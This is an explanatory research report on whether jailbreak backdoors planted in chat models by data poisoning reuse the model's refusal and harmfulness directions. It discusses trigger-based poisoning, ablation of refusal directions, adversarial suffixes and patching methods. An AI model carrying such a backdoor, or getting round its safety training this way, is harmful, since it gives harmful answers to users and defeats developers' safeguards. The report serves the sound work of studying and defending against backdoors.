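# Whether backdoored harmful behaviour reuses a chat model's refusal and harmfulness directions

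## Backdoors, refusal directions and harmfulness directions

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a language model that appears only under a particular condition. Descriptions of backdoors, such as the one in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), usually distinguish the trigger, which is the word, phrase or sentence in the input that sets off the behaviour, from the payload, which is what the model then does. Researchers have built backdoored models that switch from English to German, print gibberish, or become negative about a named company. In a jailbreak backdoor, the payload is answering harmful requests that the model otherwise refuses.

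In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, a jailbreak backdoor. The model declines a harmful question on its own but answers it when the trigger is added at the end. The trigger doesn't make the question less harmful, and it gives the model no reason to answer, unlike the role-play or cover story in an ordinary jailbreak.

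Before anyone planted the backdoor, the model could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones and refuse. The trigger may make it answer instead of refusing by switching off those existing signals (the reuse account). Or fine-tuning may have built a new route from the trigger to the answer, with the old signals still present but having no effect on the output (the separate-pathway account). Both accounts fit the same outward behaviour, so telling them apart means looking at the model's internal activations. Most of the experiments that do so rely on a few simple vector operations.

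### How a model learns to refuse, and how it learns an exception

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into a chat assistant by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data). This data can be examples of helpful replies to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones, or human judgments about which of two replies is better. The resulting refusals are so formulaic that many researchers count them just by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry" and "As an AI".

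Poisoned fine-tuning uses the same process. An attacker who controls some of the training data adds examples that pair the trigger with the payload, and the training algorithm fits them like any others. Souly and colleagues' data contained harmful questions with the trigger, which were answered, harmful questions without the trigger, which were refused, and ordinary harmless instructions. They found that whether the model learned the backdoor depended far more on the absolute number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, and this held as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

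The untriggered refusals in that mixture keep the backdoor hidden. They also train the model to keep refusing harmful requests without the trigger while it learns the exception, so whatever mechanism produces those refusals must still work after training. This is true under both accounts.

### Attack success rate, and behaviour without the trigger

The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of triggered prompts that produce the payload. For jailbreak backdoors, researchers have to choose what counts as success. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any non-refusal of a harmful request, which is easy to apply but slightly generous because it includes nonsense replies. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify each reply as complying or refusing.

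A high ASR alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor, because a model with no safety training would also score close to 100%. So researchers also measure clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts on which the model behaves normally, and sometimes near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts containing a lookalike of the trigger. Both stayed high in the Llama models that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

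They don't always. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, report how often each model complied with harmful requests before and after poisoning. These are the rates for the attack they call BadNets, whose trigger is a single fixed word:

| Model | Original, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.1% | 35.4% | 87.9% |
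| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.5% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.1% | 36.7% | 86.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.5% | 57.9% | 89.8% |

The 13B model is the clearest case because poisoning barely changed its behaviour without the trigger, while the trigger raised compliance from 9% to 91%. In the 7B model, fine-tuning also weakened refusal in general, so if its refusal signals look weaker than the original model's, the trigger may not be the cause. It is safer to compare triggered and untriggered prompts in the same backdoored model. Mistral is poorly suited to studying this because it complied with most harmful requests even before poisoning, which left very little refusal for a trigger to remove.

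### The residual stream and the difference in means

Inside a transformer, the kind of network behind all these models, every token position carries a vector: a list of numbers, 1,536 of them in one small model from the Qwen2.5 family and 5,120 in a larger one. The vector starts out as a representation of the token itself. Each layer then adds to it twice. First comes an attention step, which brings in information from the same and earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP, which works on one position at a time. Writing h for the vector at one position:

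h_mid = h + Attention(h at this and earlier positions)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer only adds to the stream, a signal that an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless some component cancels it.

Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that an activation pointing further along a given direction carries more of the concept. The simplest way to look for such a direction is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record h at the same layer and token position each time, average within each set, and subtract:

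r = mean of h on harmful prompts − mean of h on harmless prompts

Averaging removes what is specific to any single prompt and leaves the systematic differences between the two sets. Ideally the sets differ only in harm or refusal, but an accidental difference in length or style would also remain.

Three operations make use of r. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1.

- Projection: p = r̂ · h. This is a single number, how far the activation reaches along the direction. (Papers often report cosine similarity instead, which divides p by the length of h.)
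- Steering: h′ = h + a·r, where a sets the strength. A positive a pushes the activation towards the harmful mean and a negative a pushes it away.
- Directional ablation: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂. This deletes the component along r̂ and leaves the rest alone.

If h = (3, 4) and r = (2, 0), the scalar projection of h onto r is 3. Steering with a = 1 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4).

Projection only measures how strongly a direction is present in the activations. It can show that a signal is weaker when the trigger is present, but the weaker signal might be a side effect rather than a cause of the harmful behaviour. Steering and ablation change the activations while the model runs, so if the output changes, the direction has some influence on it. Activation patching also intervenes during the run, by copying in activations from another run. Steering shifts the activations by the same amount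 for every prompt, while ablation removes however much of the direction was there, which is a lot for some prompts and almost nothing for others.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this recipe to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every token position after the instruction. They then tested these candidate vectors on a small validation set and kept the one that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while disturbing other behaviour as little as possible.

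Because of that selection step, the refusal direction is defined and named by its effect on the model's output when someone removes or adds it. We can't infer from the name what the direction represents.

The main results come from prompts outside the selection data. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers ablated the direction at all layers and token positions, refusal rates dropped and the models produced unsafe completions. The researchers scored these completions both by searching for stock refusal phrases and by using a classifier that looks for harmful content, because a completion without a refusal phrase may still not answer the request. Conversely, adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused because it said yoga can be dangerous.

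Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. They also made the ablation permanent by editing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it can no longer write along r̂. This is mathematically equivalent to deleting the component along r̂ each time the model runs. The edited models' scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics barely changed. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions, fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

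One set of results from the same paper fits the single-direction account less well. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but only 22.6% of the time with it. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidance, although further analysis in the paper suggested that its wording isn't the whole explanation. With the prompt, the edited 70B model still failed to comply more than 95% of the time, so something other than the removed refusal direction presumably prevents compliance.

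### More than one direction

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) uses optimisation instead of the difference in means to find refusal directions. The method starts from a random vector and adjusts it until ablating it makes the model answer harmful prompts and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. A penalty discourages vectors whose ablation changes the model's output on harmless prompts. The resulting directions were at least as effective as the difference in means and had smaller side effects, with a 40% smaller drop in TruthfulQA performance on average.

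The paper also finds many refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, forming cones of up to five dimensions. Each cone consists of a set of mutually perpendicular vectors and all their combinations with non-negative weights, and these combinations also mediate refusal. Five shouldn't be read as a count of mechanisms, because the weakest directions in a cone performed worse as the researchers added dimensions, particularly in small models.

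Directions that are perpendicular in one layer can also affect each other after several more layers of nonlinear processing. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, the difference-in-means signal shrank in later layers. Ablating the difference-in-means direction likewise weakened the other direction's signal. They therefore set a stricter test, under which two directions count as independent only if ablating one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this test and still controlled refusal, though the effects weakened from the first direction to the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these together removed refusals more effectively than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

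It is still unclear how independent the new directions are. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised them on target responses produced by ablating or adding the original difference-in-means direction, so every new direction was trained to reproduce the effects of the old one. They acknowledge that these shared targets may hide more distinct mechanisms. To check that text in a prompt can affect at least one of the new directions, they optimised suffixes partly to suppress it. The suffixes did suppress it, and 36% of them jailbroke the model. This matters for backdoors because a trigger is also text in a prompt.

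The refusal direction then generalises naturally to a refusal subspace, the space spanned by several directions that each contribute to refusal. Ablating the whole subspace at once replaces h with h′ = h − QQᵀh, where the columns of the matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

None of this overturns the original experiment. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) accept that refusal involves several features, but show in four models that ablating the single difference-in-means direction still sharply increases compliance with harmful requests, so the other features don't preserve refusal. They call such a model fail-open, by analogy with a lock that opens when the power goes out. The claim that removing this direction is enough to stop refusal has held up well, but the separate claim that it is the only direction involved has not.

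Coalson and Hong then trained models in which redundant refusal directions do protect against ablation. Their method finds a refusal direction, ablates it along with all those found earlier, trains the model to refuse despite the ablation, and repeats. After ten rounds on Llama-3-8B, ablating all ten directions together raised the attack success rate on harmful prompts from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, where each round of training ablated only the newest direction, the same treatment raised it to 97%. The last five of the ten directions showed almost no activation on any prompts, including harmful ones. Coalson and Hong suspect that by then the model was refusing through a nonlinear mechanism that no single direction captures.

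This makes a null result harder to interpret in a backdoor study. If a trigger produces compliance but barely changes the projection onto the difference-in-means direction, the backdoor may use a separate pathway, or it may act on another part of the refusal subspace that nobody measured. It helps a little that suppressing one refusal direction tends to change the projections onto others a few layers later, even when the directions are perpendicular. But suppressing a direction that passed the stricter test would hardly change the others.

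### Harmfulness as a separate direction

The recipe has a second problem, which using more refusal directions won't fix. A well-trained chat model refuses harmful prompts, so the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts mixes harmfulness with refusal. Arditi and colleagues wrote that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple interpretation. The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters in a backdoored model, because a trigger might make the model represent a dangerous request as harmless, or the model might still represent the request as dangerous and answer anyway.

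Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pull the two apart by reading activations at two places in the prompt. A chat model never receives the bare request. Software wraps it in a template, which adds a few special tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's reply. That gives two natural reading points:

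- the last token of the instruction, where the user's own words end;
- the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing tokens, from which the model produces the first word of its reply.

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions at the last token of the instruction, and they take the refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt. Each token can attend to earlier ones, so both positions have access to the full request, and their input differs only by the template's closing tokens. Clustering and steering experiments in three chat models support the view that harmfulness is the stronger signal at the first position and refusal at the second. Arditi and colleagues had searched only the positions after the instruction, so on this account their candidate directions came from positions where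 refusal is stronger. "Harmfulness" here means the model's internal classification of a request, which can be wrong, for example when a question about killing the lights in a room sounds violent.

In the backdoored Llama, the trigger may lower the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction, both, or neither. Each signal can be measured separately.

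The trigger's position limits where its effect on harmfulness can be measured. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so activations before the trigger are the same whether or not the trigger follows. In the example from Souly and colleagues, the trigger comes after the request, so harmfulness measured at the request's last word will be unchanged, whatever the backdoor's mechanism. Researchers need to measure at the trigger's last token or later to detect an effect. But requests rarely end in a meaningless word, so some of the shift there may come from the odd ending alone. A random word in the same position is a sensible control.

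## What reuse and a separate pathway would each look like inside a model

A trigger could get a harmful request answered in four ways that are worth keeping apart:

- (a) Suppressed refusal: the model still registers the request as harmful, but the trigger keeps the refusal signal low.
- (b) Hidden harm: the trigger makes the model represent the request as harmless, so refusal never starts.
- (c) Downstream override: both signals stay at their usual levels, and a route built by fine-tuning produces the answer anyway in later layers.
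- (d) Partial overlap: the trigger adds a new backdoor direction that points partly against the refusal subspace and partly somewhere unrelated to refusal.

Suppressed refusal and hidden harm are both forms of reuse, a downstream override is a separate pathway, and partial overlap is a mixture of the two. Both forms of reuse have precedents in ordinary jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high, and that persuasive rewording sometimes lowers the harmfulness signal too.

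The table lists the measurements each possibility predicts. "Restoring" a signal means raising it, in the triggered run, to its level on the same request without the trigger.

| | Harmfulness projection with trigger | Refusal projection with trigger | Effect of restoring harmfulness | Effect of restoring refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Suppressed refusal | Unchanged | Falls to near the harmless level | Nothing to restore | Refusals return |
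| (b) Hidden harm | Falls | Falls | Refusal signal recovers and refusals return | Refusals return |
| (c) Downstream override | Unchanged | Unchanged | Nothing to restore | Nothing to restore |
| (d) Partial overlap | Unchanged or slightly lower | Falls part of the way | Little effect | Some refusals return |

Restoring the refusal signal can't distinguish a backdoor that suppresses refusal directly from one that suppresses the harmfulness signal, because refusals return in both cases. If the model computes refusal from harmfulness, restoring the refusal signal bypasses any earlier fault in the harmfulness signal. A more useful test is to restore the harmfulness signal in an early layer and check whether the refusal signal recovers by itself.

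A positive result there is good evidence of hidden harm, but a negative result is weaker evidence against it. When Zhao and colleagues steered harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, Llama-3-8B refused up to 94% of them, but Qwen2 and Llama-2 refused far fewer. So in some models, a harmfulness signal may not be enough to cause a refusal.

The same paper's reply inversion task could help here as a behavioural test. It adds a question to the prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. If the trigger hides the request's harmfulness from the model, the model should reply "No". A "Certainly" would be less informative, because a backdoor that only pushes the model towards agreeable openings would also produce it.

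If a downstream override cancels the refusal signal in a late layer, researchers will find the signal intact in the middle of the network and suppressed near the end. Finding it intact at one layer isn't enough to establish an override.

Partial overlap is easiest to see with some invented numbers. Suppose the trigger adds a vector of length 10 whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.3. The refusal projection falls by 3, while the part of the vector perpendicular to refusal has length √(100 − 9), or about 9.5. Most of the change has nothing to do with refusal, but a fall of 3 could still matter. It is also far more overlap than chance would give, since two random directions in a space of 1,536 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√1536, or 0.03. (Directions estimated from real activations aren't random, so other directions from the same model make a fairer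 comparison.)

### Activation patching on a matched pair

To find where a trigger has its effect, researchers can copy activations between two runs of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the general procedure. For a jailbreak backdoor it would go like this:

1. Take a harmful request and write two prompts with the same number of tokens, one containing the trigger and one with a neutral word in its place. Check that the model answers the triggered prompt and refuses the other.
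2. Run the untriggered prompt and save the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position.
3. Run the triggered prompt. At the same layer and position, overwrite the vector with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record whether the model now refuses.
5. Repeat for other layers, positions and requests, then copy in the opposite direction, from the triggered run into the untriggered one.

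The neutral word matters because deleting the trigger would shift every later token. When the two prompts differ in length, some software, such as *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score replies during training, copies activations position by position up to the length of the shorter prompt. If the trigger came at the end of a request, this would copy activations from the template's closing tokens onto the trigger, or from the trigger onto those tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends making the second prompt by replacing tokens, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods push the model into abnormal states.

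Patching tokens that come before the trigger changes nothing, since the trigger can't affect them. Copying every position of a layer reproduces the other run's output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove this for prompts of equal length with aligned positions. The informative patches copy only some of the positions the trigger can affect. For example, if patching the trigger's position works in early layers and patching the last position of the prompt works in later ones, the trigger's influence must have moved from one position to the other in the layers between.

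Patching only traces what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". This reveals components that process the particular person, but misses any that only detect that the answer should be a country. In the backdoor pair, both prompts contain the same harmful request, so patching won't reveal components that detect harm equally well in both runs, however active they are. Their absence from a patching map is therefore no evidence that the model has stopped detecting harm.

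Even a successful patch of this kind can't decide between reuse and a separate pathway. The copied vector contains the refusal signal, the harmfulness signal and anything new that the backdoor added. To test one signal, researchers have to copy only the component along its direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for a direction of length 1. In the notation used here, with r̂ as the refusal direction, it is:

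h′ = h_triggered + (p_untriggered − p_triggered) r̂

Here p is each run's projection onto the refusal direction r̂. The patched vector has the same projection onto r̂ as the untriggered run, and its component perpendicular to r̂ is unchanged from the triggered run.

### How much of the gap the trigger closes

A raw projection means little by itself, because activations are larger in some models and layers than in others. It helps to express the trigger's effect as a share of the normal gap between refused harmful prompts and harmless ones:

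gap closed = (p_refused − p_triggered) / (p_refused − p_harmless)

In an invented example, a backdoored model's average refusal projection is 10 on harmful prompts that it refuses and 2 on harmless prompts, a gap of 8. If harmful prompts with the trigger average 3, the trigger has closed 7/8 of the gap, or 88%. If they average 9.5, it has closed 0.5/8, or 6%.

The 88% result is consistent with suppressed refusal, hidden harm, or an override that lowers the refusal signal as a side effect. The 6% result suggests an override, unless the trigger acts on a part of the refusal subspace that r̂ misses. The spread across prompts is also worth reporting, because a trigger that closes half the gap on every prompt has the same average as one that closes all of it on half the prompts and none on the rest.

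Suppose the model refuses 96% of harmful prompts without the trigger and 4% with it, and we restore the projection to 10 while the trigger is present. Under suppressed refusal, raising the projection from 3 to 10 might bring the refusal rate back to 90%. Under a downstream override, raising it from 9.5 to 10 might increase the rate only to 5%, because the signal was already almost at full strength and the model was answering anyway.

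### Why restored refusal alone proves little

The size of the patch is crucial in this example. Suppose a researcher studying the override model adds 7 to the projection because that was the right amount in the other model. The projection rises from 9.5 to 16.5, well above its value on a normal refused prompt, and the model may well start refusing. This would show that a strong enough refusal signal can overpower the new route, but not that the trigger works by lowering that signal.

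Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues found with their yoga question. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect more systematically in *PatchBench*. They collected harmful prompts that open models had answered, then tried to repair those failures at run time. (They call their methods activation patching, but this report classes them as steering.) One method adds a refusal direction on every prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, it raised the refusal rate on the harmful prompts and their close variants from 18.2% to 87.1%, but the share of similar-looking harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 28.4%.

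An intervention that blocks most harmless prompts similar to a triggered harmful one would probably block the harmful one too, whatever mechanism the trigger uses. So a report that steering towards refusal "defeats" a backdoor is evidence about the strength of the steering. It may help someone build a defence, but it does very little to distinguish reuse from a separate pathway.

### Restoring and lowering by the same amount

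A stronger test measures how much the trigger lowers the refusal projection on each request, then adds exactly that amount back in the triggered run. It also subtracts the same amount from the untriggered run to see whether the model starts to comply. It then repeats both interventions with random directions in place of the refusal direction. In the suppressed-refusal example, the trigger lowers the projection by 7 on average, so the interventions raise the triggered run's average projection from 3 to 10 and lower the untriggered run's from 10 to 3.

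Restoring the lost signal shows whether it is sufficient to bring refusal back, while lowering the signal shows whether it was necessary for refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. They explain this with logic gates, and their explanation applies well to backdoors.

If lowering the refusal signal in an untriggered run produces compliance and restoring it in a triggered run brings refusals back, the fall in that signal accounts for much of what the trigger does, though hidden harm could still be the cause of the fall. If lowering produces compliance but restoring doesn't bring refusals back, refusal behaves like an AND gate that needs both a strong refusal signal and the absence of an override. The trigger has then weakened the signal and added an override, so restoring the signal isn't enough. If restoring works but lowering doesn't, refusal behaves like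 an OR gate, in which either of two signals can produce it. The trigger suppresses both, so restoring one brings refusals back, but lowering only one in the untriggered run leaves the other working.

If neither step works, the fall in the projection was probably a side effect, or r̂ was too narrow a target. The remedy for a narrow target is to restore the whole refusal subspace at once:

h′ = h_triggered + QQᵀ(h_untriggered − h_triggered)

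Q is the matrix from the formula for ablating the subspace. If this fails too, a separate pathway becomes more plausible, though the model could still be refusing through a nonlinear mechanism that no set of directions captures.

The lowering step can also fail because, when researchers disrupt one component, others sometimes take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about 70% of the loss. Compensation on that scale would make a signal look much less important than it normally is.

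The random directions control for general damage. If pushing the activations by 7 in almost any direction changes the refusal rate, the effect isn't specific to the refusal direction. But this control is fairly easy to pass, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses. A harder control would be an equal push along a direction that the model uses but that is unrelated to refusal, such as the difference in means between long and short prompts. Triggered harmless requests are also a useful check. The trigger should have removed little refusal signal from them, so restoring the exact amount removed should leave the model answering normally, whereas a fixed push of 7 could make it refuse.

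The result also depends on how researchers score the output. A yes-or-no count of refusals can miss a patch that moves the model most of the way to refusing. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference between two logits, which are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Here that could be the logit of a typical first word of a refusal minus the logit of a typical first word of an answer. This difference also rises if the patch merely damages the model and makes the compliant opening less likely, so researchers should read the replies too.

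### Why ablation is a poor substitute

Directional ablation sets the projection to zero regardless of how much the trigger removed. In the invented example, harmless prompts have a projection of 2, so ablation lowers the projection below its usual level for "no refusal". Zero isn't the usual level in real models either. Zhao and colleagues report an average cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.57 on refused instructions and −0.14 on accepted ones.

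Ablating the refusal direction in a triggered run is also uninformative, because the model is already complying. Ablating the backdoor direction is more informative. If that direction is separate from the refusal direction, the model should refuse triggered requests again and keep refusing untriggered ones. If the two directions largely overlap, the ablation also removes the refusal signal, and the model may stop refusing even without the trigger. If they partly overlap, the result should fall between these two.

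Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that are each active on few inputs, let researchers run similar tests one feature at a time. If a feature is active both on triggered prompts and during refusals, that is only a correlation until someone changes the feature and the output changes too. An autoencoder trained on the original model may also have no feature for a direction that the poisoning created.

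### When a patch creates the effect it seems to find

Even the exact-amount patch can go wrong. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy network that takes a number x, stores it as h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x and comes entirely from the third entry. The first entry varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

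If we patch the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the stored vector becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, as it would if the patch had replaced the real signal. But the network never used that direction to carry x. The patch turned variation in the first entry into a change in the second, which activated a dormant route to the output.

A refusal direction could mislead in the same way. One part of it might change with the trigger but have no effect on later layers, while another part causes refusal but never changes with the trigger. The projection onto the direction would fall when the trigger appeared, and restoring it would bring refusals back. Both results would suggest reuse even if the trigger worked through a separate pathway.

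Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 Small, on a task that requires choosing between two names. Patching one learned direction inside an MLP layer shifted the model's preference by 46.7% of its normal size, while patching the whole layer shifted it by −8%. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. Removing that part should have made little difference if the direction carried the real signal. Makelov and colleagues think patches to the residual stream are less prone to this problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether the original case was an illusion.

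Whichever side is right, Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest a useful check, which is to compare the effect of copying one component with the effect of copying the whole vector at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that copying the whole vector moves the logit difference 8 points towards refusal and copying only the refusal component moves it 12. The remainder must then move it about 4 points the other way. The refusal component's larger effect isn't better evidence that the trigger works through refusal, because the full difference between the two runs moves the logit difference only 8 points.

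They are mainly concerned about directions that researchers trained to have a large effect, because that training favours directions whose effect exceeds that of the full activation. A plain difference in means doesn't have this problem, but choosing the most effective of many candidate vectors partly reintroduces it. Optimised refusal directions, like those of Wollschläger and colleagues, are even more vulnerable.

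### Which model, which tokens, which comparison

Researchers also have to decide whether to estimate the refusal direction in the original model or in the backdoored one, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction without weakening the signal. If it rotates by 60 degrees, a signal of strength 10 projects to only 5 on the old direction (cos 60° = 0.5). Comparing that 5 with the original model's 10 would wrongly suggest that the refusal signal had halved. Comparing triggered and untriggered prompts within the backdoored model avoids most of this error.

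Re-estimating the direction in the backdoored model avoids the rotation problem but gives weaker evidence of reuse. Reuse means that the backdoor relies on signals that existed before the poisoning, and a new estimate may include something that fine-tuning created. It is best to use both the original and new directions, report the angle between them, and check that each still controls refusal in the backdoored model.

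The choice of tokens matters just as much. At the last token of the prompt, the model hasn't written anything yet, so a low refusal projection there can't be a result of the answer. Once the reply has begun with something like "Sure, here is", the activations also reflect those words, so a low projection may be a result of complying. But measuring only the prompt could miss a backdoor that acts only during the reply, where each new token can attend directly to the trigger. One solution is to give the runs with and without the trigger the same opening words and compare them from that point. The text of the reply is then identical, so any remaining difference comes from the trigger.

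To find out whether the trigger acts on the refusal signal, researchers have to measure the signal while the trigger is present. If the signal is as strong as it was before poisoning on prompts without the trigger, that doesn't show that the backdoor uses a separate pathway. We would expect the same result if the backdoor reused the refusal signal, because poisoned training usually preserves refusals when the trigger is absent.

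## Two comparisons without a trigger: adversarial suffixes and harmful fine-tuning

A jailbreak backdoor requires both a change to the model's weights and a special input. Two other attacks each require only one of these. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish, that makes an ordinary chat model answer a harmful request when added to the end, without any change to the weights. Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model to answer harmful requests, which it then does without any special input.

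An adversarial suffix looks much like a trigger, but nobody trained the model to respond to it, so it can only work through existing mechanisms. It therefore shows how far meaningless text can disturb the refusal and harmfulness signals without such training. Harmful fine-tuning could create a new mechanism for producing harmful answers, so it shows which of these signals training changes.

### How a suffix lowers the refusal signal

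Arditi and colleagues analysed one adversarial suffix that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one three times: unchanged, with the suffix, and, as a control, with a random suffix of the same length.

The cosine similarity between the activations at the last prompt token and the refusal direction was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to roughly the level of harmless instructions.

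Arditi and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel and can each take information from different earlier tokens. They projected every head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most to it on harmful instructions. These heads normally attend to the instruction, which contains the harmful content. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply.

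So the heads may still work normally but take in the wrong part of the prompt. A trained trigger could draw attention away from the request in the same way, which would be a clear case of reuse. But the evidence comes from one suffix in one small model, as the paper acknowledges. The shift in attention also coincides with the fall in the refusal signal, which makes it plausible that one causes the other but doesn't prove it.

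Arditi and colleagues note that their result appears to conflict with earlier work by Zou and colleagues (2023), who found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be right if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

The best evidence that the refusal and harmfulness directions are separate comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B chat models. They first removed the chat template's closing tokens from the prompt. Refusals of harmful instructions fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2. Refusal therefore seems to depend in good part on those tokens.

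To find out what each position represents, Zhao and colleagues used the exceptions to the model's usual behaviour: harmful instructions that it answered, and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" financial options. For every layer and both token positions, they averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts and of answered harmless prompts, which gave two cluster centres. They then scored each exception:

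s = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of answered harmless)

A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful prompts. At the last token of the instruction, the harmful prompts that the model answered mostly scored positive and the harmless prompts that it refused mostly scored negative, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, the signs reversed and the activations grouped by refusal. All three models showed both patterns, although in Llama-2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. The cut-off of zero is a convention, and Zhao and colleagues expect the real clusters to overlap.

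Clustering shows only a correlation, but the reply inversion task adds an intervention. In this task, "Certainly" means that a request could cause harm. Adding a direction should favour "No" if it merely makes the model refuse, and "Certainly" if it makes the request seem more harmful.

On harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed Qwen2's reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. Llama-3's results were consistent with this.

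Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They applied the refusal direction to every input token, because it had almost no effect when applied only there. This suggests that the refusal direction does not carry the model's judgment of the request, since a direction that did should have had an effect at those earlier tokens. They also had to reword the question for different models, because small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original instruction.

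The harmfulness direction varies by topic. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with other categories' refusal directions. In the inversion task, subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction made the model reply "No" to 100% of that category's harmful requests. The rate was 32% with the harmfulness direction for political campaigning and 52% with an average over all categories. In a backdoored model, a general harmfulness direction could therefore miss part of the trigger's effect on one kind of request. Estimating the direction from the same kind of requests as those in the test would be safer.

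### Jailbreaks that leave harmfulness in place

Zhao and colleagues applied the same measurements to three kinds of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewording, and templates that wrap the request in a role-play or similar set-up. Their detector, Latent Guard, averages the harmfulness score over all layers and flags a prompt if the average is positive. The table gives the percentage of successful jailbreak prompts that Latent Guard flagged, meaning that the model answered them even though their average harmfulness score was positive.

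| Model | Adversarial suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

The suffix results are the most relevant to triggers. Zhao and colleagues measure harmfulness at the last token of the user's text, which is part of the suffix here, so the suffix could have lowered that measurement, but it mostly didn't. Together with Arditi and colleagues' result, this suggests that a suffix can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

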